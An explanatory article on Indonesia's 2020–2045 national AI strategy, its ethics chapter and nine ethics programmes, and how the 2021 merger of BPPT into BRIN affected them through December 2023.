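# Indonesia's national AI strategy and its first AI ethics circular, 2020–2023

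## What was the 2020 strategy, and who wrote it?

Indonesia's national artificial intelligence strategy, known as Stranas KA, covers the years 2020 to 2045, when Indonesia will mark a hundred years of independence. The state technology agency BPPT led the drafting, and the research minister launched the strategy in August 2020. BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) has eight chapters, most of them about research, training, data and industry. One chapter covers ethics and policy, and lists rules and bodies that the state should create. The state had still not created many of these in December 2023, when the communications ministry issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics.

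### The institutions

BPPT, the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, did applied research for the state. A 2001 presidential decree assigned it to monitor and assess technology and to advise on national technology policy. It also built technology, and its projects in 2020 included a chatbot platform for government offices and a facial-recognition system to record civil servants' attendance.

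The Ministry of Research and Technology set research policy, and its minister, the economist Bambang Brodjonegoro, gave BPPT the task of producing the strategy. His second title, head of the National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN), has caused a good deal of confusion. BRIN was attached to the ministry in 2020, and the strategy lists them together as "Kementerian Riset dan Teknologi/BRIN", one of eleven state bodies whose powers touch on AI. Today's BRIN is a separate agency under the president, created in 2021, when it also absorbed BPPT. "BRIN launched the strategy" is therefore true only if BRIN means the ministry. The OECD's entry *National AI Strategy* (2025) still lists the ministry and BRIN together as responsible for carrying out the strategy, although that ministry no longer existed by then.

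Kominfo, the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, oversaw telecommunications and the internet. In 2020 it was steering a personal data protection bill through parliament, and BPPT's drafters made it responsible for getting that bill passed. It had a supporting role in AI itself. Three years later, it issued the ethics circular.

### Which rules bind

Law 12/2011 on the making of legislation sets out the forms that binding rules can take in Indonesia and how they rank.

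A statute (*undang-undang*) needs the agreement of parliament and the president. At the national level, it is the only ordinary form of law that can create criminal penalties. The president alone can issue a presidential regulation (*Peraturan Presiden*, or Perpres). It is binding, but it ranks below statutes and government regulations and may not contradict them. Because the president can use a Perpres to give orders to several ministries at once, it is the usual tool for programmes that involve many parts of government. For example, a 2019 Perpres is the legal basis for the One Data policy on sharing official data, which the AI strategy relies on heavily. A ministerial regulation, such as Kominfo's 2016 regulation on information security, is also binding if a higher rule calls for it or it falls within the minister's powers.

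Ministries use circular letters (*surat edaran*), which are not on the list, to explain, remind or recommend. Ignoring a circular is not itself illegal, but someone who does so may well break a binding rule that the circular repeats.

The strategy of 2020 had none of these forms. It was a book.

### How the strategy came about

The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *President Jokowi Tells BPPT to Strengthen Tech Innovation Ecosystems* (2021) reports that President Joko Widodo spoke of AI mastery and world domination at a BPPT meeting on 8 March 2021, seven months after the strategy's launch. These dates do not fit Asia Society's account, which traces the strategy to a remark by Widodo that whichever country controls AI can potentially control the world.

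Widodo had taken an interest in AI before that, but for a narrower purpose. On 28 November 2019, the president told business leaders that ministers had orders to replace officials of echelons III and IV, two tiers of managers in the civil service, with AI. "Our bureaucracy will be faster with AI," Widodo said, according to The Jakarta Post's *Machines taking over bureaucracy raises eyebrows* (2019). The plan depended on a bill to revise more than 70 laws that the government thought bad for investors. A Reuters report, published by Tuoi Tre News as *Indonesia aims to replace some top civil service jobs with AI* (2019), likewise described the aim as cutting red tape and attracting more investment.

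Eight days before that speech, Bambang had told an economic forum that the ministry was already under instruction to formulate a national AI strategy, for completion in 2020, according to Tempo's *Govt Eyes Artificial Intelligence Strategy Completion in 2020* (2019). BPPT had been finishing an AI innovation centre in October, according to Tempo's *BPPT Constructs Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center* (2019). This evidence suggests that the strategy began with the research ministry and its technologists, and that the president's enthusiasm helped.

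The work then moved quickly. On 20 February 2020, a BPPT director, Michael Andreas Purwoadi, gave July as the target, according to Tempo's *BPPT to Complete National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Bambang publicly put BPPT in charge of coordinating the draft on 24 February, according to Medcom.id's *Govt to Create National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). On 4 March, the head of BPPT, Hammam Riza, said he hoped a presidential regulation on the strategy would come out in July, as Rizal (2020) reported in *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence*. Such a regulation would have made the strategy binding from the beginning.

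The priorities were still changing. In February, Hammam had named health, disasters, electronic government, food and the defence industry as the five main fields, Antara (2020) reported. By the summer, disasters and defence had dropped out of the top five, replaced by education and research, and by mobility and smart cities. Tsunami prediction still became one of the "quick wins", projects meant to show results within a year, and defence kept three programmes in the industry section.

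BPPT organised the writing through five working groups with 80 places in total. It describes them as a "quadruple helix", a stock phrase in innovation policy for government, universities, industry and community. A separate panel of 19 reviewers included the minister and Hammam, as well as university professors and people from the state telecoms company Telkom and the online marketplace Bukalapak.

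Bambang and Hammam each signed a foreword in July 2020. In his, Bambang promised that all of Indonesian society would be able to comment through a public consultation, but little time remained before he launched the strategy on 10 August, National Technology Awakening Day (Antara, *Ministry launches AI strategy on National Technology Day*, 2020). Neither Antara nor The Jakarta Post reported a consultation in its account of the launch. The first version was an e-book, and BPPT's press dated the first printing December 2020.

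### Who sat in the ethics and policy group

BPPT listed the members of every working group by name and affiliation. The ethics and policy group had 19 members. Nine came from state bodies: three from BPPT, two from the cyber and crypto agency BSSN, and one each from the research ministry, the education ministry, Kominfo and the financial regulator OJK. The research ministry's member, Ismunandar, chaired the group. Four members came from universities and three from technical associations for AI, pattern recognition and computational linguistics. The other three worked for the technology companies Bukalapak, Kata.ai (a chatbot maker) and Nodeflux (a computer-vision firm).

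The group included nobody from a human rights organisation, a consumer body, a trade union or a religious organisation, although religious organisations in Indonesia have tens of millions of members. It also had nobody from the Ministry of Law and Human Rights, which the drafters counted among the eleven bodies with a stake in AI. Two of the 19 had trained as lawyers, judging by the degrees printed after their names.

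"Community", the fourth strand of the helix, meant people who work on AI, and the three technical associations were its only representatives in this group. People affected by AI systems, such as loan applicants or drivers whose work an app assigns, had no representative.

Nodeflux, a surveillance supplier, had a seat in the ethics group. Asia Society notes that the company had worked with the national police on surveillance at the 2018 Asian Games and at that year's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Indonesia. Nodeflux also had two members in the group that chose the quick wins. One quick win was a system to detect people without face masks through public security cameras, with "industry" among the parties to build it. None of this proves that the company skewed the text in its favor, and firms that build such systems know things about them that an ethics group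 needs to hear. But the ethics group had no privacy advocate, so it heard only one side of the subject.

### What the document contains

The strategy has two layers. Four *focus areas* cover what Indonesia needs in order to use AI at all: ethics and policy, talent development, infrastructure and data, and research and industrial innovation. Five *priority fields* are the places where the state most wants to use it: health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. (Some summaries, the OECD's among them, also attribute to the strategy a list of five technologies: AI, the internet of things, advanced robotics, augmented reality and 3D printing. As Tempo reported in 2019, that was the ministry's own list of interests, and only AI was to have a national strategy.)

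The drafters arrived at the focus areas by listing Indonesia's strengths and weaknesses. Under regulation, they wrote that Indonesia had no rules on AI ethics, no body to supervise AI and no national AI standard.

A roadmap then splits the work into programmes and names the institutions that should carry them out. BPPT's own totals for the focus areas are these:

| Focus area | Programmes, 2020–2024 | Programmes, 2025–2045 |
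|---|---|---|
| Ethics and policy | 9 | 1 |
| Talent development | 19 | 6 |
| Infrastructure and data | 17 | 9 |
| Research and industrial innovation | 38 | 32 |
| Total | 83 | 48 |

Another 58 programmes for 2020–2024 belong to the priority fields, with the most in health (16) and food security (14). That makes 189 in all, while the OECD counts 186. The difference matters little because the roadmap itself is inconsistent. Two finance programmes have identical contents but different codes, and two different programmes in the food security table share one code.

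Nine of the 83 early programmes, about one in nine, dealt with ethics and policy. This count is a crude measure, since a single data protection law can matter more than a dozen chatbots. After 2024 only one ethics programme remains, to improve the supervision that is supposed to exist by then. Under the plan, Indonesia would therefore build its whole system for AI ethics in under five years.

The 2020 strategy set economic output and world rank as measures of success for research and innovation. AI should raise Indonesia's gross domestic product by 10.5% by 2030 and 22.5% by 2045. Indonesia should also be among the world's top ten countries in mastery of AI by 2030, and the top five in farming and maritime uses.

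BPPT gives no calculation or baseline for its precise-looking GDP figures. They presumably compare output with that of an Indonesia that does not use AI, which nobody can observe. The roadmap schedules regular measurement of AI's effect on GDP only from 2025. Yet the opening chapter cites a study that criticised the AI strategies of six leading countries for faults including goals too vague to measure, and the drafters promised that Indonesia would do better.

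### A guide without legal force

On the title page, BPPT calls the strategy a direction of national policy, to serve as a reference for ministries, agencies, local governments and others who work on AI. The strategy is not binding, so a ministry would break no rule if it never started the programmes listed under its name, and a company could ignore the strategy entirely.

The drafters wrote that turning the strategy into a presidential regulation would legally bind every party to its targets, and they included the regulation among the nine ethics and policy programmes. They moved it into the medium term, saying that drafting such a regulation can take more than a year. In March, Hammam had hoped to have it by July. Funding was also uncertain. BPPT proposed matching the programmes to the priorities of the state's five-year development plan so that they could draw on the government budget.

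### Reactions at the launch

Iswara (2020) collected responses to the strategy for The Jakarta Post in the week of the launch, in *Care needed in new national AI strategy*. The people quoted welcomed it, but each wanted something more from it.

Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, called the strategy a statement of "good faith". The country still had to fix its internet connections, train people and build infrastructure, and Wisnu thought it needed its own cloud computing system to keep confidential information from leaking. Without preparation, Wisnu said, "we will only be spectators". Rudi Rusdiah, who chaired the Big Data and AI Association, wanted trade and industry to come first so that Indonesia would benefit economically. Rudi also asked for regulations against algorithmic errors that could harm people, and for controls to ensure that AI assists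 workers without replacing them. This last request seems at odds with the president's plan to replace echelon III and IV civil servants with AI.

The most specific criticism came from Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher at ELSAM, a human rights and policy research institute in Jakarta. She wanted fairness, accountability and transparency as the pillars of the strategy. As a warning, she cited COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend, in which the news organisation ProPublica had found racial bias. She also said the government had to protect personal data and give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

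The strategy's ethics chapter already covers most of the principles, including transparency, non-discrimination and accountability, but not the right to refuse an automated decision. It calls for those who build or run AI systems to provide human oversight, but gives people affected by a decision no right of their own.

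## What did the strategy say about ethics, and how was it to be enforced?

The ten-page chapter on ethics and policy first sets out values for AI policy, then covers the law and programmes that would put them into practice. Much of the specific ethical guidance comes from the European Union. Indonesia devised its own enforcement plan, most of which the state still had to put in place.

### Five groups of values

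BPPT presents its AI values as an expression of Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice. It sorts the values into five groups, but these do not match the principles one to one.

The first group is benefit to humanity. People should develop and use AI for good purposes, so that the public comes to trust it. The strategy lists six conditions for trustworthy AI under this heading, the most concrete part of the chapter.

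The second group is Pancasila itself, although it is supposedly the source of all five. The drafters describe a society modelled on the family, where the many come first but each person's dignity still counts, and they reject an individualistic outlook. This does not settle disputes between one person's claim and a common good, which often arise with AI. For example, a city may want cameras for public health while a passer-by wants to be left alone. A diagram in the chapter lists privacy and due process alongside citizens' constitutional duties, such as helping to defend the state, but the drafters do not explain how to weigh them. EngageMedia (2025), which works on digital rights in Asia, argued in a position paper that Indonesia should base its AI governance on human rights, including in a new roadmap that the government was then preparing.

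The third group is reliability, safety, openness and accountability. An AI system is safe if developers can test it and people can use it without danger to their safety or human rights. It is open if the government and the public can find out how its developers built it. The strategy also says a system should always be accessible or have a minimum service level agreement (a supplier's promise about how well a service will run), a provision better suited to a procurement contract than to a list of ethical values.

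The fourth group, cooperation between government, universities, business and the public, is really a working method. The fifth consists of the principles of Law 11/2019 on science and technology. BPPT lists ten: faith in God, humanity, justice, public benefit, security and safety, scientific truth, transparency, accessibility, respect for traditional knowledge and local wisdom, and state sovereignty. But Article 2 of the Government of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 11 Tahun 2019* (2019) has only nine, and state sovereignty is not among them. BPPT does not explain the addition. It may be a mistake, though it fits the strategy's wider concern with keeping Indonesian data out of foreign hands.

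### Six conditions for trustworthy AI

The first condition is human oversight, and BPPT gives three forms of it:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A doctor who confirms each AI reading of an X-ray is in the loop.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. An engineer who watches an automated traffic system is on the loop.
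- *Human-in-command*: people oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. A hospital board that decides whether to use the X-ray software at all is in command.

These forms differ greatly in cost and in the protection they give. The strategy does not specify which form suits which kind of system, so a developer could choose the least demanding one for a high-stakes use.

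Under the second condition, technical robustness and safety, developers should prevent risks, minimise unintended harm, protect systems from exploitation and have a backup plan. The third, data governance and privacy, calls for data protection, rules on who may access data, and attention to the quality of training data.

Under transparency, the strategy says that people must be able to understand and trace AI decisions, or "in other words", that they must be able to identify AI systems. These are different duties, since a chatbot can be clearly labelled as AI and still give answers that nobody can explain.

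The fifth condition ties AI to sustainable development. The sixth is headed diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, but its text covers inclusion and designing AI products that everyone can use, and does not mention biased results. A loan app could be easy for everyone to use and still unfairly reject applicants from one region. ELSAM's researcher had this kind of harm in mind when she cited COMPAS.

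### What came from the European guidelines

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had released a draft in December 2018 and revised it after a consultation. A personal summary by greentfrapp, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), lists the seven requirements in the guidelines as human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

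All six of BPPT's conditions correspond to items on this list, in almost the same order, though BPPT made some changes. The three forms of oversight also match, including their English names and abbreviations. BPPT's sixteen references include the G20's AI principles but not the European guidelines. Borrowing a well-tested list was sensible and could help Indonesian firms that work abroad.

BPPT kept only the oversight half of the first requirement. According to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, AI should empower people to make informed decisions and foster their fundamental rights, and there should be proper oversight. BPPT's version has humans supervise the machine, but the chapter contains little about the people whose lives the machine affects. BPPT also left out the European text's caveat that intervening in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

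BPPT moved accountability from the list to its third group of values and dropped some of its content. The European version calls for mechanisms to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). BPPT asks developers to be transparent so that the system is accountable. Transparency may help show who caused a harm, but it does not ensure that anyone is held responsible.

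BPPT also left out the assessment list that developers and users of AI can use to check whether they meet each of the European requirements. The European guidelines are also voluntary, but this list gives willing companies concrete steps to take. BPPT added Pancasila, the principles of the science law and cooperation among stakeholders, none of which comes with a test that a developer could apply.

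### Nine programmes

Three days after the launch, The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia sets sights on artificial intelligence in new national strategy* (2020) reported that experts wanted assurances that AI would be safe and benefit everyone. Any such assurance would have to come from the nine ethics and policy programmes in BPPT's roadmap for 2020–2024:

| Code | Programme | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|
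| 1001 | Audit and clear AI technology until the Ethics Commission exists | BPPT |
| 1002 | Apply the information security rules and turn the ministerial regulation into an agency regulation | Kominfo; cyber agency BSSN |
| 1003 | Pass the personal data protection bill | Kominfo |
| 1004 | Propose a code of conduct | BPPT; AI associations |
| 1105 | Turn the strategy into a presidential regulation | Research ministry; Ministry of Law and Human Rights |
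| 1106 | Set up the Ethics Commission | Research ministry |
| 1107 | Pass the cybersecurity and resilience bill | BSSN |
| 1108 | Set up a coordinating organisation outside government | AI associations; research ministry; Ministry of Law and Human Rights |
| 1209 | Improve joint oversight and regulation | Relevant ministries and agencies; Ethics Commission; with help from universities, businesses and AI associations |

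Two of these programmes (1003 and 1107) are bills, which Kominfo and BSSN could push for but not pass. According to the strategy, Kominfo's 2016 regulation on information security was broad enough, but the government had not implemented it well. This suggested that the plan, which consisted largely of new rules, could run into the same problem.

Earlier in the chapter, the strategy sorts AI rules into four kinds: rules for particular technologies, such as automated decisions and face recognition; rules for particular uses, such as finance or personnel management; legal liability for unintended harm; and codes of ethics. It also says that AI cannot have legal rights and duties because it is a product of human technology, which leaves people and organisations to answer for it. Yet none of the nine programmes was specifically about face recognition, automated decisions or liability. The code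 of ethics did get a programme, but it is the only one of the nine without its own section in the chapter.

### The Ethics Commission and the interim auditor

The main supervisor was to be an Ethics Commission, which BPPT took from Article 39 of Law 11/2019. On BPPT's reading, the article provides for a temporary body with members from several disciplines and three tasks:

1. to review work and decide whether it is ethically acceptable;
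2. to evaluate and supervise how people follow the code of ethics for research, development, assessment and application in their field;
3. to investigate breaches of that code and impose sanctions.

BPPT does not say what the sanctions would be. In its official explanation of the law, the Government of Indonesia (2019) mentions administrative and criminal sanctions, but those are for breaking the law itself, not a code of ethics. The code also did not exist yet, and without it the commission could not carry out its second and third tasks.

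The commission's reach is also doubtful. Law 11/2019 governs science and technology, and it defines "application" as the use of research results in engineering, innovation or diffusion. That might cover a company that turns its research into a credit-scoring product. It is harder to see how it would cover a bank that buys a finished product and uses it badly. In the strategy's opening chapter, the drafters had proposed a National Data and AI Ethics Council to supervise the responsible use of AI in society, which would have filled this gap. None of the nine programmes creates it. (The roadmap does include an AI Council, but its job is to settle disputes between those who produce data and those who want to use it.)

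BPPT also expected the commission to steer national AI policy and make sure that development followed the strategy and the national interest. Although the commission was a temporary body, the only ethics programme for 2025–2045 still relies on it.

Until the commission existed, BPPT would fill in by auditing and clearing AI, as Law 11/2019 uses those terms. A technology *audit* gathers evidence on whether a technology meets set criteria or standards, and *clearing* screens a technology by studying the effects of using it in particular conditions. Under Article 25, the central government audits and clears technology that is strategic or publicly funded. Most private AI systems would therefore fall outside these checks unless someone classed them as strategic. The auditors would also need a standard, and BPPT's drafters had written that Indonesia had no national AI standard.

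### Why the presidential regulation mattered

The ethics chapter repeatedly uses the word *wajib* ("obligatory"), but the strategy would bind nobody until the president turned it into a regulation. This step was especially important because the plan spread its nine programmes across many bodies. The regulation could also give the coordinating organisation its mandate.

It is less clear what the regulation would have meant for companies. A presidential regulation cannot create criminal penalties, and the drafters did not say whether the six conditions would become duties for private developers. The research ministry was to write the draft. In July 2023, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still described a presidential regulation on AI as possible by the end of that year.

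### The early projects

The other chapters make the state one of the main users of AI. According to Rizal, Hammam said in March 2020 that the strategy would focus on the government sector because it urgently needed AI. The ethics chapter therefore has to restrain the state as well as companies, while the rest of the strategy encourages the state to use AI.

One aim in the data section is for the state to have access to all the data it needs for its strategic interests. Unlike the preceding aim, on open data exchange between public services, it has no condition about data security and the confidentiality of personal data. The roadmap's steps for this aim are to appoint a supervisory body for each sector and decide which data are strategic. They include no court order or independent check. A charitable reading is that the drafters were thinking of sovereignty, since they define the state's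 interest here as control over the country's data and infrastructure. Kominfo, the ministry leading this work, was also responsible for the data protection bill and, together with BSSN, for supervising the law after it passed.

One of the quick wins was the face-recognition attendance system that BPPT was already developing for civil servants, who were working from home during the pandemic. Employees would record their attendance with the camera on a phone or similar device. The system would check that a live person was in front of the camera and track the employee's location. The strategy presents this as a way to validate attendance. It does not discuss whether employees could refuse, who would see the location data or how long the government would keep it. Its opening chapter lists network and data security as one of Indonesia's weaknesses because it was still easy to hack.

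The mask-detection project would use public cameras in areas under pandemic restrictions. Software would sort faces into masked and unmasked, raise alerts and feed a dashboard for policymakers. The drafters thought this would work better than posting officers in many places. The project is less intrusive than the attendance system, since software can detect a mask without identifying the person wearing it. But the drafters do not say whether the cameras' operators would keep the footage or what would happen after an alert. A camera network built to detect masks can also be used for other purposes later.

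Both projects had passed BPPT's selection. Its seven criteria for quick wins include low risk to information security, jobs and "humanity", so the drafters evidently considered both projects low-risk. No criterion requires a project to meet the six conditions for trustworthy AI, perhaps because different working groups wrote the ethics chapter and chose the quick wins. The pandemic explains some of the haste, but it doesn't explain the roadmap's plans to combine biometric data across regions and analyse public sentiment about government policies.

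*Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia’s Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, an article by the researcher Unggul Sagena for the digital rights group SAFEnet, is a mild critique of the strategy. Sagena points to weak infrastructure, a shortage of digital skills and the lack of a shared understanding of AI, and calls for forums to coordinate the use of AI and raise public awareness. He mentions a "very-soon-to-be" presidential regulation, but does not examine the ethics chapter or the surveillance projects.

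The timetable made matters worse because quick wins were to take a year at most, and the drafters expected the presidential regulation alone to take longer. The data protection bill was also a quick win and might have arrived in time, but parliament did not pass it until 2022. Until then, the planned check on a publicly funded system such as the attendance project was an audit by BPPT, the agency that was building it.

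## What became of the plans after BPPT was absorbed into BRIN?

The research minister launched the strategy in August 2020, less than nine months before his ministry ceased to exist and just over a year before BPPT did. The roadmap gave one or both of them a role in five of the nine ethics and policy programmes. Their disappearance explains at most part of the delay, because the presidential regulation, on which much of the plan depended, was late before the merger began, and two of the nine programmes survived the merger.

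### The merger

President Widodo dissolved the research ministry on 28 April 2021 (Burhani, Mulyani and Pamungkas, 2021, *The National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN)*). BRIN, which had been attached to the ministry, took over the ministry's research and innovation work. Laksana Tri Handoko became head of BRIN the same day.

Presidential Regulation 33/2021, also of 28 April, made BRIN answerable directly to the president and merged four agencies into it: BPPT, the science institute LIPI, the nuclear agency BATAN and the space agency LAPAN. *Presidential Regulation Merges 4 Institutions into BRIN* (Nurita, 2021) reported a two-year limit for the merger. On 10 August, exactly a year after the strategy's launch, Widodo asked BRIN to complete the integration immediately. Presidential Regulation 78/2021 replaced the April regulation that month, and the four agencies formally joined BRIN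 on 1 September, four months after the merger was ordered.

The agencies absorbed into BRIN became "research organisations", each answering to Handoko, according to Taqwa, Putra and Muharam (2022) in *The Existence of Indonesian National Research and Innovation Agency*. One of these, the Research Organisation for the Assessment and Application of Technology, kept BPPT's name for a while, and BRIN planned an AI showcase through it, OpenGov Asia reported. By April 2022, however, BRIN had twelve research organisations divided by subject, from nuclear energy to archaeology. Taqwa and colleagues list none for technology assessment.

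As head of LIPI in 2020, Handoko was one of the strategy's 19 reviewers, and he spoke up for it after taking over BRIN. So there is little reason to think the new leadership dropped the plans out of hostility or ignorance.

### The dispute over BRIN

In January 2022, Handoko justified the merger to Lamb and Widianto of Reuters by saying that Indonesian research lagged far behind even that of neighbouring countries. The government hoped a single agency would give researchers better access to funding and equipment.

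Some figures support the diagnosis. Indonesia published 50,145 scientific documents in 2020, according to Taqwa and colleagues, more than Malaysia (39,116) or Singapore (27,909). But researchers cited Indonesian work less. Indonesia's h-index was 258, meaning that 258 of its papers had at least 258 citations each, while Malaysia's was 373 and Singapore's was 646. The 2019 science law's drafters had also complained that research institutions lacked a clear way to coordinate. None of this proves that a merger was the right solution, since separate institutes can also coordinate by planning and budgeting together.

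Two researchers took that point to the Constitutional Court. Article 48 of the science law calls for a national agency to carry out "integrated" research, and the petitioners argued that the word was ambiguous. They wanted the court to read it as a mandate to coordinate plans, budgets and resources, which would have left BPPT and the other agencies in existence. The court held its first hearing on 21 September 2021, three weeks after the merger (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *Provision on Integration of Research Agencies to BRIN Challenged*, 2021). The judges told the petitioners to make their claim more precise and gave them time to do so, but the case did not bring BPPT back.

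Other critics objected to how Handoko carried out the merger. In *LIPI Former Chief*, Riana (2022) reports that Lukman Hakim, a former head of LIPI, said more than 2,000 employees without civil servant status had lost their jobs because of it. He spoke for a group of senior researchers and former leaders of the merged bodies, who also accused Handoko of refusing to discuss his decisions with staff. Their figure covers all the merged bodies, not just BPPT, and does not count AI staff separately.

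Researchers who kept their jobs had complaints too. Kompas' *Several Strategic Studies Stalled* (2022) reported that work had stopped on a military drone, a Covid-19 vaccine, salt technology and a tsunami early-warning programme. Akhmad Farid, an engineer who had worked on the drone at BPPT, said that BRIN now judged everyone by scientific papers alone. Most of BPPT's staff were engineers, whose job had been to build working technology. Agustan, another former BPPT employee, had built a reporting system for rice crops that was in national use. He said such applied work had become harder because researchers now proposed projects according to their own interests.

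The tsunami programme is the closest link between these complaints and the AI strategy. One of the strategy's quick wins was an AI system for predicting tsunamis, which BPPT, LIPI and other bodies were to build. Kompas does not mention AI in connection with the stalled programme, but the merger evidently disrupted the kind of work the quick win needed.

The third worry was political control. Former president Megawati Sukarnoputri, who led Widodo's party, was to head BRIN's steering committee. Sangkot Marzuki, a former head of the Eijkman Institute for biomedical research, told Lamb and Widianto that a "super body" would add bureaucracy and destroy working cultures that institutes had built over decades. Taqwa and colleagues are less alarmed. They note that the old agencies already answered to the president and could not freely set their own research policy, and conclude that BRIN need not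 threaten academic freedom if it respects the essentials. They still question whether Indonesia needed BRIN, or needed it so urgently.

### The nine programmes by December 2023

| Code | Programme | Outcome by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Interim audits by BPPT | BPPT gone from September 2021; successor unchecked |
| 1002 | Apply security rules and move them to BSSN | Unchecked |
| 1003 | Personal data protection law | Done in 2022 |
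| 1004 | Code of conduct | No evidence found |
| 1105 | Presidential regulation | Not done; a draft existed |
| 1106 | Ethics Commission | Unchecked |
| 1107 | Cybersecurity law | Unchecked |
| 1108 | Coordinating organisation | Done: KORIKA |
| 1209 | Better joint oversight | No evidence found |

"Unchecked" means only that the outcome remains to be looked up. It does not mean that the programme failed.

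Personal data protection was the clearest success. Parliament passed the bill in September 2022, and it became Law 27/2022 the following month, about two years after the strategy had listed it as a quick win. Organisations had until October 2024 to comply. Article 10 of this general privacy law became the most useful safeguard for people affected by AI. It gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decisions have legal consequences or affect them significantly. ELSAM's researcher had asked for something close to this in 2020, but the strategy's ethics chapter did not include it.

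BPPT's drafters had expected Kominfo and BSSN to supervise the law together. The final text instead requires the president to set up a supervisory agency, but none existed by the end of 2023.

Hammam Riza, the former head of BPPT, said in GovInsider's *How Indonesia’s new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth* that the team had drafted a presidential regulation in 2021 and that it was still awaiting the president's signature. In July 2023 the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade described a process at an earlier stage. It said that BRIN had set up an AI and cybersecurity research centre in 2022, partly to draft AI regulations, and that these might become a presidential regulation by the end of 2023. More detailed implementing rules would follow within two years.

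These accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps BRIN reopened the 2021 draft, or perhaps Hammam and the New Zealand embassy were describing different texts. Either way, 2023 ended without a regulation, and the government was still working on drafts in 2025 and 2026. The research centre was also an odd choice of drafter, because its three research themes were computer vision, machine learning and cybersecurity, not law or ethics. If Farid was right that BRIN rewarded only papers, its researchers had little to gain from writing rules for other ministries.

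KORIKA, whose name is short for a phrase meaning "collaboration on AI research and industrial innovation", is the one new institution that the strategy clearly produced. Its chairman was Hammam Riza, whom WAN-IFRA's *Prof. Dr. Hammam Riza* lists as head of BPPT from 2019 to 2021. KORIKA held an event in November 2021, two months after BPPT ended. BRIN's own press published the proceedings, *Prosiding Use Cases Artificial Intelligence Indonesia* (2023). Their editors, Trilaksono, Riza and Jarin, had all worked on the strategy and kept working together after the merger broke up BPPT.

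KORIKA fills two roles that BPPT had planned separately. The first, proposed in the ethics chapter, was for an organisation outside government that would support AI development and advise on policy. The second, proposed in the research chapter, was for a body to manage research and innovation programmes, and KORIKA has that body's name. Hammam's description to GovInsider is also closer to the research role. He said KORIKA would keep research programmes on track, train people and help create new industries. KORIKA also worked on policy, as part of the team working on the presidential regulation.

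BPPT's design called for a light organisation, free of political influence, with a fixed initial term of perhaps three years and an evaluation before any renewal. The state's crucial contribution was to be legitimacy, but KORIKA had to begin without the mandate that the presidential regulation was supposed to provide.

One of its projects was for Kominfo, which announced in April 2023 that KORIKA and BRIN would build tools to analyse hoaxes and public sentiment on social media, according to VOI's *Collaborating With BRIN, Kominfo Utilizes AI To Handle Hoax Content*. Semuel, a ministry official, presented this as a follow-up to the strategy, which he had helped to review. The state was going ahead with AI to monitor what people say online although the presidential regulation had still not been issued.

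**Audits and the Ethics Commission.** BRIN took over the work of both BPPT and the research ministry, so it is the obvious body to have inherited the interim audits and the task of setting up the commission. The science law does not assign technology audits to BPPT by name, so the legal duty did not end with the agency. We have not checked which part of BRIN took it on, or whether anyone audited an AI system. BRIN has an inspectorate, but it audits BRIN's own performance and finances. If the technology audits did pass to BRIN, it has the same conflict of interest BPPT had, because it also builds AI systems.

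The New Zealand embassy's report mentions a data ethics board only as a suggestion in the strategy. This is weak evidence that the commission did not exist in mid-2023, because the embassy was writing for exporters and had no need to list every committee.

The merger did not affect the bodies responsible for the two security programmes. A 2017 presidential regulation had already moved Kominfo's powers over information security to BSSN, so programme 1002 partly involved updating the rules to match a three-year-old decision. BSSN was also responsible for getting the cybersecurity bill passed. The strategy called for that law on the grounds that existing rules protected infrastructure and the public too weakly. The outcomes of both programmes are important for judging the merger, because a failure in either could hardly be BRIN's fault.

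**The code and joint oversight.** There is no sign of the code of conduct that BPPT was to draw up with the AI associations, and Hammam does not mention one in his account of KORIKA's work. Better joint oversight was the vaguest of the nine programmes, and ministries could claim to have achieved it after a few meetings. But BPPT's design gave the research ministry the job of managing relations between the government and the coordinating organisation, and that ministry no longer existed by the end of 2021.

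### Explanations for the delay

The merger removed the responsible bodies. Under Law 12/2011, a draft presidential regulation needs a sponsor in government, which convenes a committee of the ministries concerned. The strategy gave that job to the research ministry, which closed four months into 2021, the year of Hammam's draft. A new sponsor would have had to take up the text while also absorbing four agencies. This plausibly explains how a finished draft could get stuck, but it is an inference. The critics who spoke to Kompas and Reuters were talking about vaccines, drones and scientific freedom, not AI policy.

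Hammam does not blame the merger either, although he lost his agency to it. He told GovInsider that sectoral silos and a lack of focus had held back AI in Indonesia. He may have been diplomatic, since KORIKA depends on good relations with BRIN. Still, he ran BPPT when it wrote the strategy, and his account is the most direct available. His explanation fits the roadmap, which split even the nine ethics programmes between several ministries and agencies.

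The timing also suggests that the merger was not the only cause. The drafters had already postponed the presidential regulation by July 2020, nine months before the ministry closed, so whoever inherited the ministry's work had no obligation to continue it. The document's weakness and the reorganisation made each other worse. It is impossible to measure how much each contributed, but the personal data law offers a rough comparison, since Kominfo survived and its bill, which was already before parliament, passed.

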